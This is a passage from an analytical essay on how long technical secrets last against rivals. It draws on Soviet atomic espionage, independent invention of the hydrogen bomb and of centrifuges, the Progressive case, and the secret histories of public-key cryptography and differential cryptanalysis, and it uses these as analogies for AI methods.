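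Many scientists said in the late 1940s that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the only real secret, that an atomic bomb works. In his replies to readers, Wellerstein explains that Groves would have disagreed, because he wanted to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, though he didn't expect to deny it to them forever. For that purpose, industrial know-how was worth protecting even after everyone knew the principle.

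The bombing of Hiroshima made Soviet leaders willing to spend more on a bomb, though it taught them very little about physics. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, worked on the Soviet project in early 1945. In May its leaders asked for only 400 more at the main laboratory. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the American programme by then and, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), felt no urgency. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the bomb his highest priority. Soviet agents had been sending material for almost four years, but it had led to little more than a research laboratory.

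### Four years with the plans in hand

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, first saw the stolen papers in late 1942 and found the British report convincing. He couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and dropped ideas into seminars, as the Carnegie Corporation recounts, and the scientists did the work themselves. Some assumed that a second Soviet team existed, while others admired Kurchatov's scientific intuition.

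Repeating the work also guarded against deception, since Beria trusted neither his spies nor his physicists. The Soviet bomb was a near copy of the American plutonium design. Khariton, who led the design laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose that design because they were under pressure to work quickly and had information about it.

Having plans for a bomb did not give the Soviet Union the uranium to build one. In August 1945 it hadn't prospected for uranium and did not know where it would find enough. Groves thought the world's supply was small, and that December he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, explained that the Soviets lacked the heavy water for a heavy-water reactor, and that a graphite reactor would need more uranium than they could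 get. Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the following year prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them in prospecting and mining. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started up in December 1946. The first reactor for making plutonium ran into problems and had to close for a year. Enriched uranium, the other route, did not arrive until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947 but did not test one until 29 August 1949.

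The Soviet test came earlier than the Americans had expected. In 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country would need about five years to build a bomb, which pointed to 1951. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* contrasts their estimate with that of Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory. In 1948 Compton expected no Soviet bomb before 1952 and said he wouldn't be surprised if there was none before 1970. Only weeks before the test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*.

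The table sets out how long each part of the secret lasted against the Soviet Union.

| Part of the secret | Who first held it | How the Soviet Union got it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction | Columbia and Paris, March 1939 | From *Nature*, April 1939 | Weeks |
| A bomb needs kilograms, not tons | Britain, spring 1940 | Own calculation by June 1941; British report in October 1941 | 12 to 18 months |
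| Design of the plutonium bomb | Los Alamos, 1944–45 | From Fuchs and others, 1945 | Under a year |
| Proof that the bomb works | United States, July 1945 | From Hiroshima at the latest | Three weeks at most |
| Making plutonium in quantity | United States, 1944–45 | Mostly its own work, by 1949 | About four years |

### How many years the spies saved

Holloway estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years, and many others have repeated this figure. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions about two years, "according to some estimates". These figures depend on when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without espionage, which no one can observe, so it matters how people arrive at them.

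According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, in 1951 the Soviets tested a bomb half the weight of the Nagasaki weapon and twice as powerful. If Kurchatov's team could do that, they could presumably have built some bomb of their own design by then, so espionage would have saved them two years at most. But by 1951 they had spent years with the American plans and had successfully tested a copy, so they might have needed longer without that help.

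The problem with plutonium leads to a similar figure. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test when Fuchs reported the problem, and without his report they might not have discovered its spontaneous fission until their own reactor was producing some, late in the 1940s. Los Alamos needed about a year, with almost its whole staff on the problem, to build a working implosion bomb after that discovery. A Soviet team that made the same discovery in 1948 or 1949 would probably not have had a bomb before 1950.

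People who give the spies less credit point to the materials. A country can test once it has both a workable design, at date $D$, and enough plutonium or enriched uranium, at date $M$. Roughly, then,

$$\text{test date} = \max(D, M).$$

A stolen design makes $D$ earlier, but this helps only if the design would otherwise have been ready after the material. Suppose the Soviets would have had their plutonium in the summer of 1949 regardless. Stealing the American design saved them two years if their own would have been ready in 1951, but no time if it would have been ready by then anyway. The spies also sent information about reactors and enrichment, which may have made $M$ earlier, but Wellerstein thinks the Soviets had to work out most of the production side themselves. He considers the total time saved very hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work.

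Kurchatov believed that the hundred tons of German uranium oxide saved a year on the experimental reactor. That year was not necessarily a year saved on the bomb, but this one lucky find may have saved about as much time as the low estimate for the whole spy network.

After 1991 Russians argued over who deserved credit for the Soviet bomb. Retired intelligence officers claimed much of it, but Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the idea that spies rather than physicists had produced the bomb. They pointed to what Soviet physicists had done before 1941, according to *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993). Khariton had his own reputation to defend, but a senior official of the Russian foreign intelligence service, who had reason to claim more for the spies, also said that the physicists did most of the work, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*.

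Higher estimates usually credit espionage with the whole error in the American forecasts, such as the four years between the CIA's expected date of 1953 and the actual bomb in 1949. But part of that error came from misjudging how much uranium the Soviet Union would find and how many people it would put to work. Seitz and Bethe, who knew nothing about Fuchs, missed by two years. One to two years seems about right to me on this evidence, but a figure near zero is possible if plutonium was the only bottleneck.

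### Khan's centrifuges and the Cox Report

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole part of the production process. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a contractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning cylinders separate uranium's heavier and lighter forms. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts. Knowing the suppliers was valuable because Pakistan could buy from European companies what it could not yet make. Even so, Pakistan did not produce highly enriched uranium until the early 1980s.

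Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China gave Pakistan the blueprints of a bomb in 1982 and enough enriched uranium to make two. He thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. When Khan later offered Libya a complete system for making weapons, it was unclear who in Libya could have operated it. Libya had mainly money, while Pakistan had trained scientists, a government that kept paying for decades, and Khan himself, who had seen centrifuges in a working industry.

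The value of a theft is even harder to judge when the thief already has a weapon. In a report published in May 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most modern. Part of the evidence was a Chinese document that a volunteer had given the CIA in 1995. The committee reported that the CIA later decided the man was controlled by Chinese intelligence.

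American intelligence agencies, in their own assessment a month earlier, had agreed that China obtained classified information by espionage and that this information had probably sped up its work on new warheads. They also listed conferences, open publications, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own research as sources, but could not determine how much each had contributed. A group of scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox committee more sharply, for factual errors and for claims that its evidence did not support. China had tested its first thermonuclear bomb in 1967, so the dispute was about how it had later made warheads smaller. A competent programme could have worked out at least part of that alone.

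In a related case, prosecutors accused Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, of copying the computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information in 2000, and nobody proved that he had given anything to China. Dennis explains that the potential loss worried officials because between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests had served to check such codes. A thief who copied them would get some of the results of those tests without conducting any himself, though he would still need people able to judge when a simulation was wrong.

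Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain did not need to steal the bomb's secrets. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs himself came back to help with the British bomb. When Congress cut off cooperation in 1946, British scientists knew more than any spy could have passed to Moscow, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Stalin had started earlier and spent without limit. The stolen plans told his scientists which design would work and spared them at least one dead end, but they still had to find the uranium and build the reactors.

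## The hydrogen bomb and the centrifuge: independent invention

Klaus Fuchs cannot have given the Soviet Union the workable design for a hydrogen bomb, because British police arrested him in February 1950, a year before anyone in America had that design. Soviet physicists still tested a bomb of this kind in 1955. Whether that was independent invention depends on how the term is defined.

An invention counts as independent if the second inventor worked without the papers, products or people of the secret's holder. The two devices don't have to be identical, as long as the second inventor's knowledge is good enough for the same use. Someone who knows that the thing exists, or has read the same textbooks, still counts as independent. Someone who got a hint from an insider is harder to classify, and such hints come up in the nuclear cases.

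### How often people discover the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both devised the calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four astronomers saw sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office on 14 February 1876 a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray, who had also developed a telephone. The legal dispute lasted until 1879, according to Brian Potter, quoted in the blog Roughly Daily (2025).

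Robert Merton, another sociologist, called such cases multiples. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person ever made. In one of his examples, which resembles a kept secret, the English scientist Henry Cavendish died leaving many discoveries that nobody else knew about, and others made them again.

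Merton's claim is difficult to refute because he can explain any discovery with a single discoverer as one that nobody else had time to make. In their list, Ogburn and Thomas also credited both Kant (1755) and Laplace (1796) with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace worked it out in far more scientific detail. Someone who wanted to use the theory would not have found the two versions interchangeable. Many of the paired inventors, though independent of each other, read the same books and bought the same equipment. A rival without those books and equipment might not have managed it.

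The biggest problem is that nobody counted the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do better. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5% of projects would be overtaken before the end. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of the proteins there had more than one team working on them independently. The figure for American patents is much lower, at about 0.02%. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

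These figures can stand in for $r$, the yearly chance that outsiders discover a secret for themselves. If $r$ stays constant, the chance that nobody has found it after $t$ years is

$$(1-r)^t.$$

Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2 to 3% chance of being found each year, it has a 54 to 67% chance of going unfound for twenty years. He also tries a rate of 10% for important ideas, which lowers that chance to 12%. Over a century, the chance of an idea going unfound is 8% at a yearly rate of 2.5% and about one in 40,000 at a rate of 10%.

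The measured rates of independent invention probably understate how often people reinvent secret discoveries. Once somebody publishes a discovery, the people best able to make it independently move on to other problems, but they keep looking if the discoverer keeps it secret.

The rates also vary widely with how important an idea seems beforehand. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its most important ideas but little in the details. Rivals are therefore less likely to discover an exact recipe independently than the principle behind it, but they may not need that recipe if they can find another that works.

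When war separates scientists, ideas that few people are looking for can remain unknown to one side for years. During the First World War, the share of citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem that nobody around him was working on. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on it, and nobody had hidden that work very carefully, but he learned of it only when he asked a Soviet colleague.

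Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) is more cautious about inevitability than his 1961 slogan. He argued that discoveries become inevitable only under certain conditions, and that these are poorly identified because historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many tried and failed. He warned that a hard problem might go unsolved for a long time if governments paid only one or two groups to work on it to avoid duplication. Merton meant this as advice to people who wanted more discoveries, but the same reasoning implies that a ban could lower $r$ by reducing the number of people working on the forbidden problem, even if it could not hide what they already knew.

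### Four countries after the United States

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Los Alamos physicists expected it to be a simple upgrade of the atomic bomb. According to Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, Edward Teller spent nearly a decade on ideas that did not work. In early 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought him a suggestion, which Teller developed into the first workable proposal. The United States tested it in November 1952. Officials had imposed a gag order on technical discussion of the bomb in 1950, about a year before anyone knew how to build one.

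The table gives each country's first test of a full hydrogen bomb. The last column gives the time since the country's first atomic test, a rough measure of how long its physicists took to develop a hydrogen bomb once they had the atomic bomb it requires.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Time after the American test | Time after its own atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
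| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | – | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3 years | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 14 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 15 years 10 months | 8 years 6 months |

In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that used some fusion but was more limited than a full hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues arrived at the principle of the full hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1954, about three years after Teller and Ulam. Fuchs had sent Moscow some of the early American ideas, and historians have argued over whether one of them contained a useful clue. Some have also suspected that Soviet scientists learned something from the radioactive debris of American tests, which drifted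 around the world, but veterans of the Soviet programme denied this.

British scientists knew the wartime thinking at Los Alamos and could study debris from other countries' tests, but the United States resumed helping with weapon design only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. The scientists' first attempt, in May 1957, produced a much smaller explosion than they had hoped for. They succeeded that November.

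China had lost its Soviet advisers by 1960, before it had tested a bomb of any kind. Chinese accounts credit a group under the physicist Yu Min with finding a workable idea for the hydrogen bomb in late 1965. I know of no documented theft, but most of the evidence for independent work comes from the Chinese programme itself.

France was the last of the five nuclear powers to develop a hydrogen bomb, even though it had tested an atomic bomb four years before China. After the Chinese hydrogen bomb test, Wellerstein reports, President de Gaulle asked an administrator whether France would be the only one of the five to fail. Pierre Billaud, a physicist in the French programme, later wrote that a senior British weapons scientist, William Cook, told the French in 1967 which approach was right. By Billaud's account, his colleague Michel Carayol had already proposed it that spring, but it was one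 idea among several and had attracted little attention. France also had little highly enriched uranium until about that time, so a shortage of material contributed to the delay.

The Defense Science Board task force used these cases to argue that elaborate secrecy by both superpowers had not delayed Britain or China for long. China's delay was more than fourteen years if measured from the first American test, but less than three if measured from its own first atomic bomb, before which it could not have used the secret. France, an American ally, fits the argument less well, because it spent eight years looking for something that the British could apparently have explained in a sentence. Its experience is consistent with another of the task force's views, that classification might sometimes work better against friends than against enemies.

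The four later countries took a combined total of about 22.5 years to get from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. That is one success for every five or six years of work by a country, or about 18% a year for each country. This rate is too high as a general estimate because it includes only countries that succeeded. Even so, the 2 or 3% typical of ordinary science would be a poor guide to a secret that several governments badly want.

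### Why it helps to know that a thing works

None of the four later programmes was strictly independent, because the people working on them all knew that somebody had already built a hydrogen bomb. That knowledge affects how long people will keep trying when their attempts fail.

Suppose a laboratory can think of ten approaches to a problem. It believes there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works and a 50% chance that none does, and it considers all ten equally likely to work. After eight fail, the chance that one of the remaining two works is one in six, or one in twelve for each, and a sensible ministry might stop funding the work. But if a rival has already demonstrated a solution, and the laboratory is sure that it is one of the ten, each remaining approach has a one in two chance of being right.

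Teller worked for years without knowing that a hydrogen bomb could be built. The Soviet physicists who started again after their own failures knew that the Americans had exploded a very large device in the Pacific, and by the summer of 1967 the French knew that four other countries had succeeded.

Knowing that something works does not reveal which approach to take. The French knew for most of a decade that a hydrogen bomb was possible, yet they took longer to build one after their first atomic test than the Americans had, though they did not work hard on the problem for all of that time. A hint such as Cook's is far more valuable to a laboratory that has already listed the candidate approaches, because it eliminates nearly all of them at once. It is also very hard to guard against, because the person giving it need not hand over a document or explain any details.

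### A journalist and the last secret

The public learned about the two weapons in very different ways. Smyth had written little about the Nagasaki bomb, and outsiders assumed that it worked like the simpler Hiroshima one. In 1951, at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, David Greenglass, who had spied at Los Alamos, described the Nagasaki design in open court with the Atomic Energy Commission's approval. The judge asked newspapers to be discreet, but they reported what Greenglass said. The secret became public partly because the government wanted to convict people who had passed it to the Soviet Union.

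The design of the hydrogen bomb stayed out of print for much longer, and for most of that time journalists were content not to pursue it. In 1974, three years after *The New York Times* won the right to publish the Pentagon Papers, a member of Congress asked one of its executives whether the paper would print plans for a nuclear weapon. He answered that the hydrogen bomb was the classic case of information a government was entitled to protect.

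Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, unintentionally helped to change this. In a 1976 book he criticised the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb but declined to reveal what he called the "one truly central technological fact" about it. Howard Morland, a young journalist and Vietnam veteran without extensive scientific training, took this as a challenge. He believed that secrecy kept ordinary citizens from arguing about nuclear weapons, and he spent two years reading public sources, talking to former laboratory staff, and trying out ideas on physicists who had no access to classified information.

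*The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, agreed to publish the result, and in 1979 the government went to court to stop it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, sensitive information about nuclear weapons counts as secret from the moment anyone has it, even if they worked it out in a library. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government argued that Morland had probably got classified information from somebody, and that his article was secret even if he hadn't. His lawyers showed how he had assembled it from unclassified sources, including children's encyclopaedias.

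The government weakened its own case with mistakes, including the accidental release of classified material. Then a college newspaper printed a different account of the secret. Officials, who by then thought they might lose, declared the case moot and withdrew. As a result, no court ruled on whether a person's own deductions can be born secret. Morland's article appeared that November.

Morland's work was part independent invention and part leak. He pieced the design together himself, but some of the people he talked to had worked in the laboratories, and York had told him that only one important thing was left to find. By suing, the government showed everyone else that it took his answer seriously. Much of the secret's protection had come from people choosing not to look for it, so one determined person was able to uncover it.

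The secret was kept from the general public for more than twenty-eight years, from the idea in early 1951 to Morland's article. It lasted only about three years against the Soviet Union, the country that Washington most wanted to keep it from. All five declared nuclear powers had tested hydrogen bombs by the time the article appeared.

Journalists at Morland's press conference were bored. Some of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought publication had been rash, and a former official of the American arms control agency later judged that it had increased neither public scrutiny nor pressure for arms control. According to Wellerstein, no additional country developed hydrogen bombs between the article's publication and the end of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. He concludes that knowledge was not the main obstacle, since a country would also need atomic bombs, trained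 people and a large nuclear industry.

This is good evidence that publishing the principle was not enough to spread the weapon. It is weaker evidence that secrecy was useless before 1979, because every country with the industry to use the idea had already found it by then. France might have had its hydrogen bomb a few years sooner if Morland had published in 1962.

Wellerstein also describes how the value of old secrets changed as officials came to fear a different enemy. In the 1990s they worried about compact modern warheads and regarded the bulky designs of the Second World War as too primitive to matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 they worried about terrorists, who could never build modern warheads but might attempt a crude weapon. The old designs looked dangerous again, although the general ideas behind them had by then been public for half a century.

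### Three physicists at Livermore

Morland only had to satisfy an editor, not design a working weapon. The Livermore laboratory had already run a more demanding test in secret. From 1964 to 1967, its Nth Country Experiment examined whether a few competent people with no access to classified information could design a credible atomic bomb. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next try to build one.

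David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. All three had recent doctorates in physics and knew nothing about weapons beyond what any physicist might have read. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons staff sent back the result it would have given. They chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because the easier one seemed too simple to show what they could do.

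They finished in about two and a half years, after some three person-years of work. Livermore's weapons designers judged the design credible, though nobody built or tested it.

The wartime designers at Los Alamos needed far more people, but they lacked several advantages that Dobson and his colleagues had. Dobson's team knew from the start that atomic bombs work, and Greenglass's testimony had made the general idea of the Nagasaki design public thirteen years earlier. They also had nuclear physics textbooks that did not exist in 1943. Their experiments were imaginary, whereas a real team would have had to build the equipment and run each test, and might have misread the results. The people who supplied the imaginary results knew the answers, although they were supposed to report only what each experiment would have measured.

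The physicists also never had to obtain or handle any plutonium, the part of the work that had delayed the Soviet Union even with stolen plans. The experiment still shows that by the 1960s keeping the design secret gave little protection against a state with a few good physicists, so any protection had to come from the difficulty of making the material. The American government kept the experiment itself secret for decades.

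### Centrifuges without Khan

If the material is the real obstacle, it matters whether countries can also work out for themselves how to make it. Gas centrifuges are the most worrying case because a centrifuge plant is smaller and uses less electricity than plants that enrich uranium by older methods. Khan's theft has made it seem that countries have to steal or buy centrifuge technology.

R. Scott Kemp, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, challenged that view in a 2014 article on the history of centrifuge programmes. He argued that the basic machine is a technology of the 1950s and 1960s, that small teams in several countries had built working versions with modest resources, and that many developing countries could now do the same without foreign help. If so, governments cannot rely on export controls on specialised parts to stop a determined state. Kemp thought they would have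 to work harder on the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

Later centrifuge teams also had a shared source available. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom Soviet forces had captured at the end of the war, worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union. After his release he reproduced his machine at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s, largely from memory, and his reports circulated openly before Western governments agreed in 1960 to restrict the subject. Teams that started later could know that a simple centrifuge worked and roughly what sort of machine it was. They did not steal anything, but their success is little evidence of how quickly people would have invented it from nothing.

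The countries that bought from Khan are difficult cases for both sides of the argument. Iran began its centrifuge programme in the mid-1980s, obtained designs and parts from Khan's suppliers, and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. Libya bought much of what it needed but never got a plant working. Kemp could argue that these states did badly because they relied on imported designs and never trained engineers who understood them, while a defender of export controls could argue that Iran lost years looking for parts and materials it could not buy openly. Politics and poor management also slowed both countries, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused.

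Kemp's evidence is strongest on getting a basic centrifuge to run. A weapons programme needs hundreds or thousands of centrifuges running together for long periods, and a team that has built one good machine may still be years from achieving this. Export controls probably have more effect at this stage, because the state needs large quantities of special materials and a foreign supplier may notice the orders.

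## Secrets in mathematics and software

Secrets in mathematics and software are the technical secrets most like methods for building AI. A few people can find the idea without a factory, test it within days and copy it at almost no cost. A mathematician can rediscover a secret cipher method with a computer and a good problem to work on, whereas anyone who wants a plutonium bomb has to build reactors. AI methods differ in that a full-scale test of a new training method can take a great many chips, though researchers can often try it on a small model first.

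Rivals in mathematics and software don't need scarce materials such as uranium, so how long a secret lasts depends mostly on how many outsiders are working on the same problem and whether anyone reveals the answer.

### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. An army with thousands of radios spent much effort delivering keys. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wondered whether the shared key was necessary. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* traces his interest to an earlier American idea, in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, and the sender needs no key.

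In a January 1970 report, Ellis proved that written messages could in principle work the same way, but his proof relied on tables far too large for anyone to use. GCHQ secretly knew that such a method was possible but did not have a usable one.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a practical method in November 1973, by his own account in one evening. The receiver multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, written by Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson in 1974, used powers of numbers instead. Williamson conceded that the security of his method depended on nobody finding a good way to reverse the arithmetic.

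Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford University, knew nothing of this when they published the idea in 1976. Small numbers are enough to show how their key exchange works. Two people openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power, and both get the same remainder:

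$$19^{6} \equiv 8^{15} \equiv 2 \pmod{23}.$$

They can now use 2 as their key, although neither sent it. An eavesdropper who saw 8 and 19 would have to work out the secret powers. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows how to do it in a reasonable time with well-chosen numbers hundreds of digits long.

In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a system based on prime factors, now called RSA. Cocks's method was a close variant.

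| Piece of knowledge | Known at GCHQ | Known in public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can encrypt without first sharing a key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, mid-1976 | About six and a half years |
| A working system based on prime factors | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About three and a half years |
| Key exchange using powers | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About two years |
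| GCHQ had all of this first | From 1976, when there was a rival claim | Official disclosure, December 1997 | About 21 years |

The gap between secret and public invention was sometimes shorter. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed a cruder way of agreeing on a key in 1974, four years after Ellis. Williamson seems to have devised his key exchange in 1974 but wrote it up only in August 1976, so his documented lead over the public inventors was very small.

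The Americans had no hint that anyone had succeeded, unlike the French and Soviet physicists who worked on the hydrogen bomb. They were looking for a solution because computer networks were spreading and couriers could not deliver keys to everybody on them. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method, whereas Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed less than a year after Diffie and Hellman set the problem in public. If Cocks could solve it in an evening, GCHQ's delay was mostly because so few people knew about the problem.

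GCHQ gained little from its lead in public-key cryptography because it had not put the method to use by the time outsiders published it. It still kept its work secret for two more decades. LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists* says the agency wanted to hide how closely it worked with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). On 16 December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, the cryptographer Matt Blaze pointed a mailing list to Ellis's own history on a British government website, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. The Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson questioned the agency's claims, but Schneier on Security reports that experts believed them. The Aperiodical recounts that GCHQ's director later released two of Ellis's original papers to accompany a speech at MIT.

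### An attack that stayed hidden for sixteen years

A method for breaking ciphers stayed secret much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, using small substitution tables called S-boxes. IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables, and the NSA had been involved in the design, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

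*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes a general attack on ciphers similar to DES. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference from round to round. Differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was faster than trying all $2^{56}$ keys for versions with up to fifteen rounds but not for DES's full sixteen, a suspiciously narrow margin.

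IBM's design team for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) already knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, told Biham and Shamir this shortly before they sent their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, to the publisher. His paper *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* later described some of the safeguards the team had built in. Because of them, an attacker using the method needs the encrypted versions of more than $10^{15}$ bytes (about a thousand terabytes) of text he has chosen.

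According to an article on SolarSPELL, a digital library, the journalist Steven Levy writes that the NSA asked IBM to keep the technique quiet. The article also gives Coppersmith's explanation that the technique worked against many ciphers and that publishing it might harm national security. So IBM's knowledge stayed secret for about sixteen years. The NSA's lead may have been longer, since it is unclear when its own mathematicians first had the idea.

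One discovery stayed secret at least twice as long as the other, though both came from the same decade and the same kind of mathematics. Demand probably explains much of the difference. Many people could see that delivering keys was a nuisance, but few academics in the 1970s had any reason to want a general method for breaking ciphers. The excitement over public keys also drew many newcomers to that subject instead.

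IBM had also strengthened DES, the obvious target, so anyone who tried the method on it would have got disappointing results and might well have given up. Biham and Shamir say in their book that the Japanese cipher FEAL motivated the first version of their attack. FEAL appeared in the late 1980s and was much more vulnerable to the attack than DES. Once researchers had a vulnerable cipher to practise on, several were soon working along similar lines. Biham and Shamir also thank Henri Gilbert and Matthew Kwan, who had carried out related attacks on some of the same ciphers.

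The S-boxes themselves were public all that time. They resist differential attacks much better than randomly chosen tables would. Anyone could have discovered this by testing for it, but the secret survived because outsiders didn't know what to test for.

### The NSA and the academics

In the summer of 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing and discussing cryptography might break arms export laws. He said he was writing as a private citizen. *Scientific American* had just offered readers a copy of the RSA paper in return for a stamped envelope, and MIT held back thousands of copies for months while lawyers considered the matter. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself so that they would not bear the legal risk. Nobody was prosecuted, and MIT eventually mailed the copies.

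The American government's next attempt had more legal force, because a 1951 law lets it forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. In spring 1978 it issued such secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for an encryption device, and to a group of inventors in Seattle for a voice scrambler. Davida and the Seattle group both went to the press. The government withdrew Davida's order within a few months and the Seattle group's by the autumn. Such orders could not have stopped a mathematician from publishing a result without trying to patent it.

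Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education proposed that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers on cryptography before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors sent papers, but the field kept growing, and researchers held regular open conferences from 1981 on.

Breit's scheme for papers on fission, also voluntary, had worked much better than the NSA's, but the physicists of 1940 feared Germany and agreed that the knowledge was dangerous. Many cryptographers in 1981 thought the public needed good encryption and that the NSA wanted to be able to read everyone's messages. The NSA also had no hold over researchers abroad, including Biham and Shamir, who did their work in Israel.

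In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

The government had more success restricting products. Until around 2000, export rules kept many American firms from selling strong encryption abroad. The rules delayed the use of encryption methods but hardly slowed their spread, as the methods had been in textbooks for years.

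### Ciphers inside products

Some firms and standards bodies have tried to keep a cipher secret while selling it to thousands of customers. Cryptographers have advised against relying on such secrecy since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole design but not the key. A user can change an exposed key the same day, but replacing a cipher in a million devices takes years.

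Rivest designed RC4, a fast and very short cipher, in 1987, and his company licensed it to software makers as a trade secret. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted code for it to a mailing list, and people with licensed copies confirmed that its output matched theirs. It is unclear whether an insider leaked the cipher or an outsider worked it out from a program. Seven years is a fairly long time for it to have stayed secret, since every customer had it on disk in a form that a patient programmer could reverse-engineer. RC4 remained popular after it became public, until researchers had found so many weaknesses that internet standards banned it from web encryption in 2015.

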